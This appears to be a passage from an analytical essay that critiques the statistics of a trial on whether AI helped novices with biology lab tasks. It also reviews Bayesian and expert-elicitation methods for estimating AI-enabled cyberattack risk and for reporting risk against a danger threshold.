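Forecasts about misuse are sometimes easier to check, because researchers can run experiments. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work that could be relevant to biological weapons. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Over eight weeks, the participants used harmless materials to attempt five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus.

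The main outcome, which the team had fixed in advance, was completing the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The team later fitted a Bayesian model to all five tasks:

| Analysis in Hong and colleagues | Success with AI ÷ success without | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Three central tasks, direct comparison | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |
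| Three central tasks, later model | 1.32 | 0.69 to 2.35 |
| A "typical" single task, later model | 1.42 | 0.74 to 2.62 |

The first and last rows estimate different things, so they could both be right. The first two rows concern the same outcome, and the change of direction between them comes from the model. The direct comparison relies on nine successes. One more success in the AI group would have raised the ratio to 0.99, and two more to 1.18. The later model assumes that the effects of AI on the five tasks are related, so it uses results from the other tasks to adjust its estimate for the central three. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, which pulls the estimate above 1.

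That assumption is reasonable, but not obviously right. AI models gave participants usable instructions for growing cells, and 69% of the AI group succeeded at that task, compared with 55% of the others. For assembling DNA, the models often suggested the wrong sequences and materials. If AI helps with one kind of task and not another, success at the first is weak evidence of success at the second. Hong and colleagues tried other statistical models and found broadly similar pooled estimates, though the results for individual tasks differed. They also chose the pooled analysis after the trial, when they knew there had been too few successes.

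Even the result for growing cells depends on which participants are included. The difference just missed statistical significance among everyone in the trial (P = 0.059), but it was significant among those who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions (P = 0.025). The second comparison is less reliable, because people who were doing badly may have stopped coming, and AI could have affected who stayed.

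All three intervals in the table include 1, so the trial doesn't show whether AI helps or hinders. It was also too small to show that AI makes little difference. By the team's calculation, it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The team had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, and experts and superforecasters had predicted 12% and 27% in a survey. Both groups expected far more people to finish than did, which is a reason for caution about elicited probabilities in general. Their prediction that AI would roughly double the success rate may still be right, because a doubling lies inside the first interval.

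The abstract's conclusion that AI "did not substantially increase" completion of complex procedures is slightly too strong, because the interval reaches 2.62. A fairer summary would be: "Four of 77 beginners completed the central tasks with AI and five of 76 without it. The trial was too small to rule out a large effect in either direction. A later analysis of all five tasks suggests a modest benefit but is also consistent with no benefit."

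Absolute numbers would also help. If 66 in every 1,000 beginners finish the central tasks without AI, the later model's estimate is about 87 with AI, with an interval of 45 to 155. Readers should not cube the 1.42 for a typical task to estimate the effect on finishing all three. That gives 2.9, more than twice the same model's estimate of 1.32.

These ratios don't measure the risk of an attack either. The trial left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and it separated tasks that an attacker would have to combine. It also used AI models from mid-2025. Hong and colleagues warn against using the results as an estimate of the worst that leading models could do.

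### Putting a number on AI-enabled cyberattacks

An analyst needs a further model to estimate harm from evidence about abilities. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) presents one. For each of a set of attack scenarios, it first estimates the risk without AI, using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics. It then estimates how AI changes that risk, based on scores in Cybench and BountyBench, two tests of AI systems' hacking ability. It combines the estimates in a Bayesian network, a set of linked probabilities where each depends on earlier ones.

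The hardest part is deciding how much a given test score should change each probability. There is little history to learn from, so the method relies on experts. The companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), describes a modified Delphi process, in which experts typically give estimates, see what the others said and revise. The analysts fit a distribution to each quantity and sample from these distributions many times. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) defends relying on experts by pointing out that American regulators use them to estimate the risks of nuclear power plants.

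In the biology trial, beginners who used AI models did not complete the central tasks more often than those who didn't, even though the models had outscored experts on written biology tests. If experts had assumed at this step that higher test scores lead directly to more successful attackers, they would probably have overestimated the effect. Agreement at the end of a Delphi process is also weak evidence, because the participants, like Gao and Xiao's AI agents, have seen each other's answers.

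The cyber model includes two checks that other risk estimates could copy. It compares the estimates of human experts with those of language models given the same job, and it treats the causes of the increase in harm separately from the causes of the uncertainty. A simplified version with invented numbers shows why the second check matters. Expected harm is the number of attackers, times the attacks each one makes, times the share that succeed, times the damage from each success:

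| Factor | Estimated multiplier due to AI | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Number of attackers | 1.2 | 1.1 to 1.3 |
| Attacks per attacker | 2 | 1.8 to 2.2 |
| Share that succeed | 1.5 | 0.75 to 3 |
| Damage per success | 1 | 0.9 to 1.1 |

Together, the multipliers give 3.6 times as much harm. On a logarithmic scale, the number of attacks per attacker accounts for 54% of that increase but only 2% of the uncertainty. The share of attacks that succeed accounts for about 95% of the uncertainty. Research should therefore start with how much that share would rise, although its rise is not the main reason for the increase in harm.

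### Below the threshold

No law described earlier requires an AI developer to publish a probability of harm, so a risk report can just state that a new AI model is below the company's danger threshold. That statement leaves out how close the estimate was to the threshold and how much the result depends on the model used to estimate the risk.

Suppose a company sets its threshold at a fivefold increase in expected harm from cyberattacks and uses the estimates in the last table. The central figure of 3.6 is below the threshold. But if the four errors are independent and each range covers 95% of the probability, the combined range runs from about 1.8 to 7.3, and the true increase has about an 18% chance of exceeding five. Replacing the central estimate for successful attacks with 2.1, which is well inside its range, would put the central result just over the threshold.

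The company could report this as follows: "We estimate that this model would multiply expected harm from cyberattacks by 3.6, with a range of 1.8 to 7.3. Our threshold is 5. Most of the uncertainty is about how many more attacks would succeed, which we estimated from expert judgement alone. If the model multiplies the success rate by more than about 2.1, it is over the threshold."
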